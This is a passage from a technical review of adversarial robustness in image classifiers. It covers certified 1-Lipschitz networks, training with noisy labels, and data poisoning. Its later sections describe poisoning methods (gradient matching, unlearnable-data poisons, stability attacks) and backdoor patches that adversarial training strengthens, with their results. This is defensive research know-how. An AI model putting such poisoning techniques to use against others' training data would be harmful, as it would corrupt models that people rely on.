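The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, wrapping pixels around to the opposite edge, and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some entries.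 The slope is always 1 or −1, so small changes keep their length, whereas ReLU erases changes to negative entries.

On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). They trained some of their networks on additional images generated by a diffusion model.

| Weights and training data | No perturbation | l2 0.14 | l2 0.28 | l2 0.42 |
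|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million, original images | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million, original images | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These results are better than those of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks at nearly every radius. One older design, trained without generated images, certified 49.0% of images at radius 0.42, but it classified only 71.6% of unperturbed images correctly.

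On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. Another, trained for a radius of 1, reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network in Hu and colleagues' comparison. The ImageNet tests of Araujo and colleagues used the same norm and radius, which allows a rough comparison with adversarial training:

| ImageNet, l2 radius 1 | No perturbation | At radius 1 | What the second figure measures |
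|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.9% | 30.7% | Accuracy under attack |
| Adversarial training with layer penalty | 51.9% | 33.8% | Accuracy under attack |
| LipNeXt, two billion weights | 41.0% | 22.4% | Certified accuracy |

The comparison probably understates what adversarial training can do, because Araujo and colleagues used an older network and trained it against l∞ rather than l2 attacks. Even so, their network was more accurate than LipNeXt on unperturbed images, where accuracy is measured without any proof. Fixing the Lipschitz constant therefore makes a network less accurate on ordinary images, in addition to producing pessimistic certificates.

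### Why the last column mixes two quantities

Accuracy under attack can overstate robustness, so the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 30.7%. Certified accuracy can understate robustness, so LipNeXt's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 22.4% to 41.0%.

Resistance to attack and ease of certification can also occur separately. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which can always be certified because an input's exact distance to the decision boundary is easy to compute. Its margins may still be tiny, which would make it easy to attack. A network may also be hard to attack without there being a practical way to prove it. This is the case with adversarial training because its approximate attack finds only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and minimising a lower bound guarantees nothing about the worst case.

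Tests against attacks have often overstated robustness. Khan and colleagues recount that when the creators of AutoAttack retested 49 published defences, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. Khan and colleagues nearly made a similar error. In preliminary tests, their attack was designed to increase the classification loss and the Lipschitz penalty together, which drew it away from the perturbations that cause errors and made the networks look much more robust than they were.

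Certificates have a different source of error, which can make them underestimate an input's distance to the decision boundary. For two classes and a score with Lipschitz constant 1, the certified radius equals this distance only if the score falls at a rate of 1 along the whole shortest path to the boundary. If it falls more slowly anywhere on that path, the radius is smaller than the distance. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to keep the slope at exactly 1, so that the two would be equal.

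The choice of norm makes headline figures even harder to compare. Most ImageNet results for adversarial training use an l∞ radius of 4/255, while LipNeXt's certificates use l2. With 150,528 pixel values, an l∞ perturbation of 4/255 can have an l2 length of up to 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1. An l2 certificate of radius 1 therefore covers all l∞ perturbations only up to about 0.66/255. The 56.1% for an adversarially trained Swin transformer and the 22.4% for LipNeXt measure robustness to different sets of perturbations, and the first figure comes from attacks while the second is proven.

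### Too little data for both methods

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that a 1-Lipschitz network can represent a robust classifier, at least on its training images, despite its lower accuracy. They trained one for 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with a loss that demands large margins. Its certified accuracy on the training images was almost perfect even at an l2 radius of 1, but its results on test images were much worse. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also did much worse on test images than on training images.

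Prach and Lampert also built a single 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy when trained with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.14 when trained with another. They found no setting in which the architecture both generalised well and was highly robust.

Their explanation is that robust classification needs more data, which they prove for an artificial problem. Every input has many large entries, each 1 or −1, and a tiny last entry of size δ whose sign gives the label. The large entries also determine the label, but through a rule chosen at random from all possible rules. A classifier that reads the last entry is always right on unperturbed inputs. An adversary can set that entry to zero with a perturbation of size δ, so a robust classifier has to learn the random rule.

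With 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 16 large entries, which have 65,536 possible combinations. The training set contains labels for at most 1.5% of them, and no method can do better than chance on the rest. Any method's average accuracy under attack is therefore below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. The accurate but fragile classifier can use the last entry as its score, which makes it 1-Lipschitz. Its margins are tiny, so capping the Lipschitz constant gives no useful protection.

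Real images are less extreme but show a similar pattern. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. Removing the first 512 leaves only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the remaining components reached about 85% test accuracy. The first 16 components hold about 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached only about 43% test accuracy, even though it learned its training images almost perfectly.

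They then kept only the first 16 components and those after the 512th. An ordinary network still reached 86% test accuracy, but certified accuracy was only 35%. Much of the information that generalises easily therefore lies in directions where the images vary little, so a small perturbation can erase it.

More training data helps, as expected from this explanation. Each time Prach and Lampert doubled the number of CIFAR-10 training images, with the amount of computation fixed, certified accuracy at radius 0.14 rose by about five points. More computation on the same images helped much less. If the trend continued, raising certified accuracy from 60% to 80% would take four doublings, from 50,000 images to 800,000.

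LipNeXt's results fit this trend. Enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million weights without generated images lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The larger network reached 54.9% when trained with generated images. For 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, the supply of training images now seems to limit robustness more than the cap on the Lipschitz constant does.

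## Experiments on wrong training labels

A classifier has to be steep to fit a wrong label among correct ones, so training that discourages steepness should make wrong labels harder to fit. Experiments partly confirm this, but the benefit depends on whether the training method applies each given label to nearby inputs and whether the wrong labels follow a pattern.

### Spreading a label or keeping a prediction constant

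Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", but its correctly labelled neighbours have already led the network to give the picture a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". In ordinary training, the loss on this picture is −log 0.1, or 2.3. Adversarial training first looks for the nearby point with the highest loss, which is where the network gives "dog" its lowest probability. If that probability is 0.03, the loss is −log 0.03, or 3.5. Adversarial training therefore pushes the network harder towards the wrong label, and does so throughout the ball around the picture.

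In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) traced adversarial attacks in a toy problem with three classes. Attacks computed with the correct label moved examples towards the decision boundary, while attacks computed with a wrong label moved them into the interior of their true class. *Combining Adversaries with Antiadversaries in Training* therefore proposes reversing the perturbation for examples that are probably mislabelled, so that it lowers their loss.

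Label-free adversarial regularisation instead penalises the difference between the prediction at the picture and the most different prediction nearby. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 at the picture and 0.7 at the worst nearby point, the penalty falls as the two numbers get closer, whichever class the network ends up predicting. The ordinary loss on the picture still favours its wrong label, "dog", but the neighbouring pictures favour "cat", and the penalty discourages the abrupt change needed to fit both.

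### Wasserstein Adversarial Regularization

Damodaran, Fatras and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Regularization (WAR) on Label Noise*, designed a method around this difference. Write p(x) for the network's predicted probabilities at x. The basic form of their objective is

loss(p(x), y) + β · max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of D(p(x + r), p(x)),

where D measures how much two predictions differ and β sets the strength of the penalty. TRADES has the same form. The gradient of D is zero at r = 0, so they find the worst direction with one round of power iteration on the matrix of second derivatives.

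If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the objective amounts to training on a softened label. Dividing it by 1 + β gives the cross-entropy loss for the label

(y + β · p(x + r)) / (1 + β),

minus β/(1 + β) times the entropy of p(x + r), a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. (The published lemma gives the entropy a weight of 1/(1 + β), because its proof drops a factor of β.)

Suppose the network's worst prediction near the mislabelled cat picture is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". With β = 5, the softened label gives "cat" 0.67 and "dog" 0.33, so it favours the correct class. With β = 0.5, it gives "dog" 0.73 and favours the wrong one. If the network has already memorised the wrong label and predicts "dog" with probability 0.9 nearby, even β = 5 gives "dog" 0.92. The method therefore depends on the network learning the general pattern before it memorises exceptions. Damodaran and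 colleagues leave the penalty out for the first 15 passes through the data because they had observed that the network does not overfit to wrong labels that early.

They also interpret the penalty as a local Lipschitz constant. If D is a distance, the largest change within the ball is at most ε times the local Lipschitz constant of the predicted probabilities. Training averages this change over the examples, so it penalises average steepness near the data, as adversarial training does. Their benchmark experiments use an l2 radius of 0.005, far smaller than the distance between typical images, so the balls around a mislabelled image and its neighbours don't overlap. The benefit therefore probably comes from the softened labels and a generally less steep network.

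### A different cost for each pair of classes

A penalty strong enough to remove wrong labels can also smooth away a complicated boundary between two similar classes. Damodaran and colleagues therefore replace D with a Wasserstein distance between the two predictions, which multiplies the probability moved between classes by a cost for each pair. If 0.3 of the probability moves from "cat" to "dog", the distance is 0.3 times the cost for that pair. They set each cost to e^(−m), where m is the distance between the two class names in word2vec, which places words of similar meaning near each other, so similar classes get a high cost.

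According to Damodaran and colleagues, a high cost between two classes leaves the boundary between them less smooth. This is hard to derive from the formula, since changes between high-cost classes add the most to the penalty, so training should suppress them most. Their fast approximation of the distance may partly explain the discrepancy, since it is above zero even for two identical predictions unless the network is certain.

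The experiments on WAR use simulated noise that swaps labels between similar classes, such as coats and shirts. The table gives test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In Co-Teaching, two networks select low-loss examples for each other. The "equal costs" column gives results for WAR with the same cost for every pair of classes.

| Data and noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | Label-free penalty (Kullback–Leibler) | WAR, equal costs | WAR |
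|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 40% | 78.9% | 86.8% | 89.7% | 86.0% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 88.9% | 86.1% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 76.2% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 74.2% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 58.8% | 56.6% | 65.4% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 55.8% | 51.0% | 58.9% |

Without label noise, WAR stayed within half a point of ordinary training on all three datasets. With noise, the Kullback–Leibler version was nearly as good as WAR and did better on CIFAR-100 at 20%, so most of WAR's gain came from label-free regularisation in general. With equal costs, WAR did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise. A smoothness penalty therefore doesn't always help, and its effect depends heavily on how it measures changes in prediction.

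Accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty, β. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the Kullback–Leibler version reached 77.5% at β = 0.5, 81.4% at β = 5 and only 57.4% at β = 20. WAR rose from 77.1% to 86.7% over the same range, which supports the claim that class-dependent costs prevent too much smoothing. These figures come from one run per setting. Choosing β is also harder without correctly labelled examples to check accuracy on.

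The simulated noise may be milder than it appears from the rates. On Fashion-MNIST, only five of the ten classes have labels changed to another class, so probably well below 40% of all training labels are wrong.

### One example with a global penalty

A penalty on the global Lipschitz constant can also correct wrong labels. For a synthetic dataset, Finlay, Calder and colleagues plot the function that minimises average loss plus λ times its Lipschitz constant. The function matches the labels on a large portion of the data when they are all correct. When 10% of the labels are wrong, it assigns the mislabelled points to their correct classes.

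This shows that such a correction is possible, but little more. The experiment uses one artificial dataset with few wrong labels, and the researchers don't compare the result with ordinary training or try other noise rates. A smaller λ could have let the function fit the errors, since Béthune and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz network fitted almost every random label on CIFAR-100. The penalty would also be less likely to correct a tight group of points that all had the same wrong label.

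### What adversarial training does with noisy labels

Adversarial training can resist wrong labels even though it spreads them to nearby points. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, placed 23 points in a square of side 1 and gave two of them the wrong label. A network trained in the ordinary way predicted the wrong class in a small region around each of these two points. With adversarial training at a radius of 0.08, these regions shrank as the number of attack steps increased, and disappeared with four steps.

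The next experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST with between 10% and 40% of the labels changed. After 100 passes through CIFAR-10, ordinary training fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, while adversarial training fitted far fewer of the wrong ones. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network was nearly as accurate on test images as one trained without label noise. On CIFAR-10, label noise still reduced its accuracy, but the accuracy did not decline late in training as it does with ordinary training.

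Zhu and colleagues argue that correct examples outnumber wrong ones, so perturbed copies of the correct ones smooth out the area around each wrong label. In the toy problem, the balls are large enough for this to happen directly. On CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.031, and Yang and colleagues' measurements showed that the images are far enough apart for a network to fit even random labels throughout every ball of that size. The resistance to wrong labels on CIFAR-10 probably comes from how networks learn, because a change to the network that helps with many correctly labelled cats also affects the prediction for a mislabelled one.

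In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave all training images random labels, which left no correctly labelled majority among an image's neighbours to favour the true class. Standard adversarial training could fail to converge, but TRADES memorised the labels. A network can therefore have enough capacity to fit random labels on perturbed images, and a penalty that does not use the labels does not prevent this.

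Adversarial training does not always make networks robust to label noise, although the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that it does. *Nrat*, which proposes a noise-tolerant form of adversarial training, finds that the standard form typically performs worse as the noise rate rises. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which label noise reduced both ordinary and robust accuracy, though robust accuracy fell less. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the random labels. Zhu and colleagues found much more resistance on the same dataset, perhaps because the network, the attack or the length of training differed.

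### Counting attack steps to find wrong labels

Zhu and colleagues look for wrong labels by counting the steps of projected gradient descent needed to make an adversarially trained network's prediction differ from the given label. A low count is a warning sign, because an attack should need few steps if the network has not fitted a wrong label. The count is zero if the prediction already differs from the label. It roughly measures the distance to the decision boundary, and so the ratio of margin to steepness.

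With 20% random label noise on CIFAR-10, the step count separated wrong labels from correct ones better than the loss did, although a high loss is the usual sign of a wrong label. The advantage was clearer when 40% of the labels were changed to an adjacent class in the list, because the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples then overlapped heavily.

Zhu and colleagues use the count to relabel data during adversarial training. They replace an example's label with the network's prediction if the example has a low count and a high loss. With 20% random label noise, the resulting network labelled attacked images more accurately than one adversarially trained on the uncorrected labels.

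A low step count can also mean that an image is unusual. Correctly labelled images with low counts included oddly shaped eights and deer against confusing backgrounds. Removing every example with a low count would therefore remove some rare cases that a classifier needs to learn.

### Label noise from the attack itself

Adversarial training may also add label noise to correctly labelled data. Suppose ten people would all call a photograph "cat", but only nine would after an attack has altered it. Adversarial training still labels the altered photograph "cat" with full certainty. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, count this mismatch as 10% label noise.

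For a one-step attack on an ideal classifier that outputs the true label probabilities, they prove that this noise is at least

(ε/2) · (1 − q) · σ/L − smaller terms.

Here q is the average true probability of the given label, L is the local Lipschitz constant of that probability, and σ is a lower limit on its curvature. The bound grows with the perturbation radius when the radius is small. It also grows with the ambiguity of the images.

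They use this to explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while the network keeps improving on its training images. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with an l∞ radius of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 47.4% to 41.4% at the end of training, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 82.7% to 84.9%.

Several experiments fit the explanation. Ordinary training on a fixed set of adversarially perturbed images also led to overfitting when the perturbation radius was large, but training on images with very strong random noise did not. In adversarial training, a smaller radius or clearer images reduced the overfitting. Dong, Liu and Shang then replaced each label with a mixture of 80% of the predicted probabilities of an earlier adversarially trained network and 20% of the original label. With these labels, robust accuracy peaked at 49.1%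 and was 48.8% at the end of training.

This is good evidence that overly certain labels contribute to robust overfitting. But softened labels also pass on what the earlier network learned about similarities between classes, so they could help even without label noise. The noise also differs from an annotator's mistake, since "cat" is still the best single label for the altered photograph.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, give further evidence for the memorisation account. In ordinary training with wrong labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights can grow late in training, when the network memorises the errors. They found the same growth in adversarial training on the original labels when robust overfitting began. To reduce this overfitting, they mix each label with a running average of the network's own predictions, which requires no separately trained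 network. They report robust accuracy of up to 56.4% and a gap of 0.4 points between training and test performance.

### Wrong labels that change in every pass

Adding wrong labels can reduce robust overfitting. Before each pass through the data, NoiLIn flips a share of the labels at random, then trains adversarially on the result. The share starts at 5% and rises whenever robust accuracy on a separate set of correctly labelled examples falls, up to a limit of 60% for standard adversarial training.

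The table compares NoiLIn with label smoothing, which moves a fixed part of each label's probability to the other classes. All rows are for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack uses an l∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.1% | 43.3% |
| With 10% label smoothing | 48.6% | 43.4% |
| With label smoothing on NoiLIn's schedule | 48.7% | 45.2% |
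| With NoiLIn | 48.7% | 47.9% |

A network can memorise a wrong label that stays the same, but not one that changes in every pass. Over many passes, random flips average out to a softened label. With ten classes and 40% of labels flipped, the average target is 0.6 for the given class and about 0.04 for each other class. Label smoothing on the same schedule gives roughly the same average targets but prevents much less of the decline, so the variation between passes seems to matter too.

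The effect of flipped labels also depends on where they are used. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues used them only to compute the attack and trained on the correct labels, accuracy on unperturbed images rose and robust accuracy fell. The attack moved the images with flipped labels away from the decision boundary, so they were no longer adversarial.

NoiLIn also outperformed standard adversarial training when 5% to 50% of the CIFAR-10 labels were already wrong. These original errors were random and stayed the same throughout training, while the ones NoiLIn added kept changing. NoiLIn needs some correctly labelled examples, which is a greater limitation here because someone with only noisy data may have none.

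### Smoothness compared with selection

Selection methods try to find the wrong labels and stop training on them, instead of making the classifier smoother. WAR beat Co-Teaching in all six noisy settings in the table above, even though Co-Teaching was given the true noise rate. But Co-Teaching dates from 2018, and later methods are stronger. DivideMix treats examples with high losses as unlabelled and trains on them using the network's own predictions. UNICON does something similar but selects equally from every class, so that easy classes do not dominate.

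In *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared both of these methods with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They combined wrong labels with small, deliberate changes to the training images. The table, which includes their own method, ERAT, gives test accuracies averaged over seven ways of altering the images.

| Simulated label noise | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | DivideMix | UNICON | ERAT |
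|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, random | 23.3% | 58.3% | 32.4% | 42.9% | 84.7% |
| 40%, to a similar class | 18.5% | 76.4% | 23.9% | 45.4% | 86.0% |
| 60%, dependent on the image | 15.8% | 14.8% | 25.1% | 39.6% | 84.2% |

Adversarial training did better than both selection methods in the first two rows, and no better than ordinary training in the third. The altered images make the comparison unfair to DivideMix and UNICON, which have no defence against them. The third row, though, shows a weakness of smoothness itself. In one example of this noise, 27,634 of the 50,000 training images had the same label. Only about 5,000 of them can have belonged to that class, so more than 22,000 must have come from the other nine classes, or about 2,500 from each. Most of the other labels appeared only about 2,000 times each. In many classes, the wrong label was therefore probably more common than the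 correct one, and a smooth classifier that followed the most common label would be wrong.

ERAT combines label selection with smoothness training that needs no labels. It scores each example by the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the given label, and keeps the labels of the lowest-scoring examples. It also adjusts how many it keeps from each class, so that an overrepresented label doesn't dominate. It discards the other labels and trains the network to make the same prediction on each of those images and on adversarially perturbed copies of it.

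ERAT's results suggest that selection and smoothness work better together than either alone, at least when both images and labels are corrupt. They don't show how WAR would compare with DivideMix or UNICON on unaltered images, which would be the fairest test of smoothness against selection. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10, UNICON reached 95.6%, ordinary training 95.2%, ERAT 93.8% and adversarial training 89.1%. If most labels are correct and nobody has altered the images, adversarial training therefore sacrifices a lot of accuracy to protect against a few errors.

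### Real labelling mistakes

Nearly all these experiments use simulated noise. The main exception is Damodaran and colleagues' test on Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from online shops. Its labels come from the surrounding text, and about 62% of them are correct. Ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy, a method that corrects the loss with estimated rates of confusion between classes reached 69.8%, and WAR reached 70.7%.

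The gain of about two points on Clothing1M is much smaller than the 16-point gain on CIFAR-100 with 40% simulated noise. One reason may be that the Clothing1M network was pretrained on ImageNet and had only five passes through the new data in which to memorise wrong labels. Errors in shop text may also follow patterns that a smooth classifier learns along with the correct labels.

Paleka and Sanyal found that human annotators' mistakes mostly affect unusual pictures and harm robustness less than random errors do. But such pictures have few close neighbours, so a smoothness penalty has little correct information nearby to use. Counting attack steps is also less useful for finding these mistakes, because an unusual picture tends to have a low count whether or not its label is correct.

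## Experiments on poisoned training data

Random labelling errors push training in many directions and partly cancel out, but a poisoner can make every change push the same way. Adversarial training is a strong defence against poisoning meant to ruin the model's accuracy on everything. It also defends against poisoning meant to cause one chosen error, but with substantial drawbacks, and it sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to backdoors.

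### Small changes to every training image

Some people poison their pictures to stop others from training on them. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a social media company that imperceptibly alters its users' photographs before publishing them, so that a model trained on copies fails on unaltered pictures. The labels stay correct, so checking them does not expose the poisoning.

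The attack by Fowl and colleagues starts with a network trained on clean data and perturbs each training picture until that network misclassifies it. For example, the poisoner can alter every picture of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat, but keep the label "dog". A new network trained on these pictures learns that faint cat-like patterns mean "dog", and later classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. Perturbing all CIFAR-10 training images with l∞ changes of 8/255 reduced test accuracy from 94.6% to 6.3%, which is worse than guessing. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the perturbed pictures with the classes the first network assigned to them, accuracy rose to 75.7%, which supports this explanation.

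Adversarial training should help if its perturbation radius is at least 8/255, because the radius then covers the original of every poisoned picture, as explained earlier. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves the resulting guarantee for any classifier and uses a toy problem to show what adversarial training changes.

In one example problem, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label on average, and many weak features each average 0.01 times the label. Every feature has noise of standard deviation 1. With 40,000 weak features, the best classifier is right 98.7% of the time. A poisoner who can change each feature by 0.02 can reverse the average of every weak feature. The best classifier for the poisoned data then gives those features weights of the wrong sign, and is right on only 9.0% of clean inputs. With adversarial training at a radius of 0.02,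 the best linear classifier gives the weak features zero weight, since a perturbation of that size could reverse the average of any of them. It uses only the strong feature and is right on 84.1% of clean inputs. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but not the accuracy the weak features could have added.

Tao and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with six attacks of l∞ size 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

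| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Each image pushed towards another class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each image pushed towards its own class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One pattern per class, pointing to another class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| One pattern per class, pointing to the same class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
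| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |
| Changes made by a specially trained network | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |

Adversarial training on the poisoned data gave almost the same accuracy as adversarial training on clean data, so adversarial training itself accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap to 94.6%. Fowl and colleagues report a similar accuracy of 83.0% for adversarial training against their own attack. The best of the other defences they tried, adding noise to the training gradients, reached only 24.6%.

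Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more on larger datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.1% to 47.9% for a ResNet-50 on unpoisoned ImageNet. The adversarially trained Swin transformer described earlier lost only seven points, but its training radius of 4/255 would not cover a poison perturbation of 8/255.

A trainer usually doesn't know how large the poisoner's changes are. Tao and colleagues found that, against l2 poisons, adversarial training with too small a radius left much of the damage, while too large a radius slightly reduced accuracy. The best radius was about 0.4 for patterns computed for a whole class, 0.25 for changes computed for each image, and 0.1 for random patterns. Their standard l2 poison had size 0.5, so a radius somewhat smaller than the guarantee requires can work better in practice.

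### Poisons designed against adversarial training

The guarantee's upper limit is the adversarial training loss on the poisoned images, so it gives little protection if the poisoner can keep that loss high. The attack in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the loss high by making the classes overlap. One version pushes each image's internal features away from the centre of its class, and another pulls them towards the centre of the nearest other class (*A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, 2025).

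This attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 13.3 percentage points when the poison and training radii were both 8/255. Wen and colleagues report that earlier attacks lowered accuracy by about a seventh as much, and that discarding 83% of the training data would cause the same drop. The result is an exception to the earlier consensus that poison hardly affects adversarial training with a large enough radius. The drop is still far smaller than the nearly 90 points that poisoning can cause in ordinary training.

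A poisoner can also attack the robustness that adversarial training is supposed to provide. If poisoning moves a picture by ε and a later attack moves the original by ε in the opposite direction, the attacked picture is 2ε from the one used in training, so training with radius ε does not cover it. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes a poison that cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 51.7% to 0.57%. Robust accuracy on the training images stayed above 90%, so a trainer who checked only those images would not notice the attack. Tao, Feng and colleagues later called this kind of threat a stability attack.

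### Attacks on one chosen input

In a targeted attack, the poisoner changes a small share of the training images so that the model misclassifies one particular unaltered picture, for example by labelling a dog as a bird. The distributional guarantee barely restricts such an attack because it limits only the average loss.

Gradient matching is a strong poisoning method. Suppose a poisoner wants a network to classify a particular image of a dog as a bird. The poisoner perturbs correctly labelled images of birds so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the dog image with the label "bird" would. The network then learns to classify the dog as a bird, even though that image is not in the training data.

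Ordinary adversarial training searches for perturbations that raise the loss on the image being perturbed. A poisoner perturbs training images to lower the model's loss for a wrong label on a different image. A large enough perturbation radius may cover both kinds, but the model then has to resist many perturbations that no poisoner would use. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) therefore generate poisons and train the model on them.

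1. Assign each image at random to a poison group, with probability 0.75, or to a target group.
2. Choose the most common label in the poison group as the wrong label for the targets.
3. Perturb the poison group for five steps, using an attack such as gradient matching, so that training on it would make the current network give the targets the wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

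The network thus keeps seeing the poisoned pictures together with the correct answers for their targets.

Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, this defence reduced the share of successful attacks from 90% to zero in 20 trials, although that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The attacker knew the defence and prepared the poison on a network trained with it. Ordinary accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes. Training against gradient matching also protected against several other attacks, including one whose success rate fell from 69.5% to 10%. Protection was weaker against the Convex Polytope attack, whose success rate fell from 90% to 40%.

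Geiping and colleagues compared defences in a setting where the victim retrains only a network's last layer. The attacker perturbed 1% of the images by up to 16/255 so that their features collided with the target's.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Noise added to training gradients, strongest setting | 85% | 69.8% |
| Adversarial training, radius 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% |
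| Adversarial training, radius 16/255 | 5% | 59.0% |
| Training on poisons, probability 0.5 | 70% | 89.8% |
| Training on poisons, probability 0.75 | 10% | 88.6% |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% |
| Filtering by activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% |

Ordinary adversarial training stops this attack, even at half the poison's radius, but it lowers accuracy by 14 points, compared with three for the specialised version. The two filters did better than either. This setting suits them because the poisoned images gather around the target and stand out, and because Geiping and colleagues gave the spectral filter the number of poisoned images to look for. When the victim trained a whole network on poison made by gradient matching, the filters protected much less than training on poisons did.

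A low Lipschitz constant may partly explain why these defences work. An l∞ change of 16/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of at most 3.5, so it can move the image's features by at most 3.5 times the local Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute them. If that constant is small enough, the poisoner cannot move a bird's features as far as those of the dog. In Geiping and colleagues' plots, the poisoned images no longer gathered around the target once the network had the defence. Much of the protection also remained when they used the defence only for the original network and retrained its last layer in the ordinary way; 20% of attacks then succeeded. They did not measure the constant, so this explanation is untested.

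### Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Backdoor triggers often lie far outside the usual perturbation radius. With a radius of 8/255, an adversary can reduce the contrast of a black-and-white checkerboard by only about 6%. A cap on the Lipschitz constant does not rule out such a trigger either, since even a 1-Lipschitz score can change by as much as the input does.

In 2020, Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training makes some backdoors more effective. They put a small patch on 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, these images make up half of the class. The table shows how often the patch made the network predict the target class for other images.

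| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.2% | 64.1% | 3.9% |
| Adversarial training | 67.2% | 99.9% | 65.4% |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 5.7% | 75.6% | Not tested |
| Both | 52.1% | 99.5% | Not tested |

Because the labels are correct, an ordinary network can learn the target class without the patch, for instance from faint patterns typical of that class. Adversarial training makes those patterns unreliable, while the patch remains a dependable sign of the class. Weng and colleagues' maps of which pixels most affect a prediction fit this account, since they show the adversarially trained network relying more on features that people would also recognise. According to the meta-review for NeurIPS (2020), which published the work, robust models tend to pick up triggers that are consistent with the class. This narrower claim describes the finding better than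 a general conflict between the two kinds of robustness does.

Lipschitz regularisation gave mixed results, with the backdoor succeeding less often on MNIST and more often on CIFAR-10. This regularisation alone left both networks with no accuracy under attack, so it may have been too weak to test the idea. Stronger methods made the backdoor more effective. A certified training method that bounds the network's output over the whole l∞ ball raised the backdoor's success rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%. In another CIFAR-10 test by the same researchers, increasing a gradient penalty raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 13.2% and the backdoor's success rate from 45.3% to 99.3%.

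Adversarial training also affected other backdoor defences. Two filters found 48% to 50% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images when half of the target class carried the patch, and about 10% when a tenth did, which is no better than picking images from that class at random. By contrast, a repair method cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to zero by reconstructing the trigger from the finished network and then training the network to ignore it.

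### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

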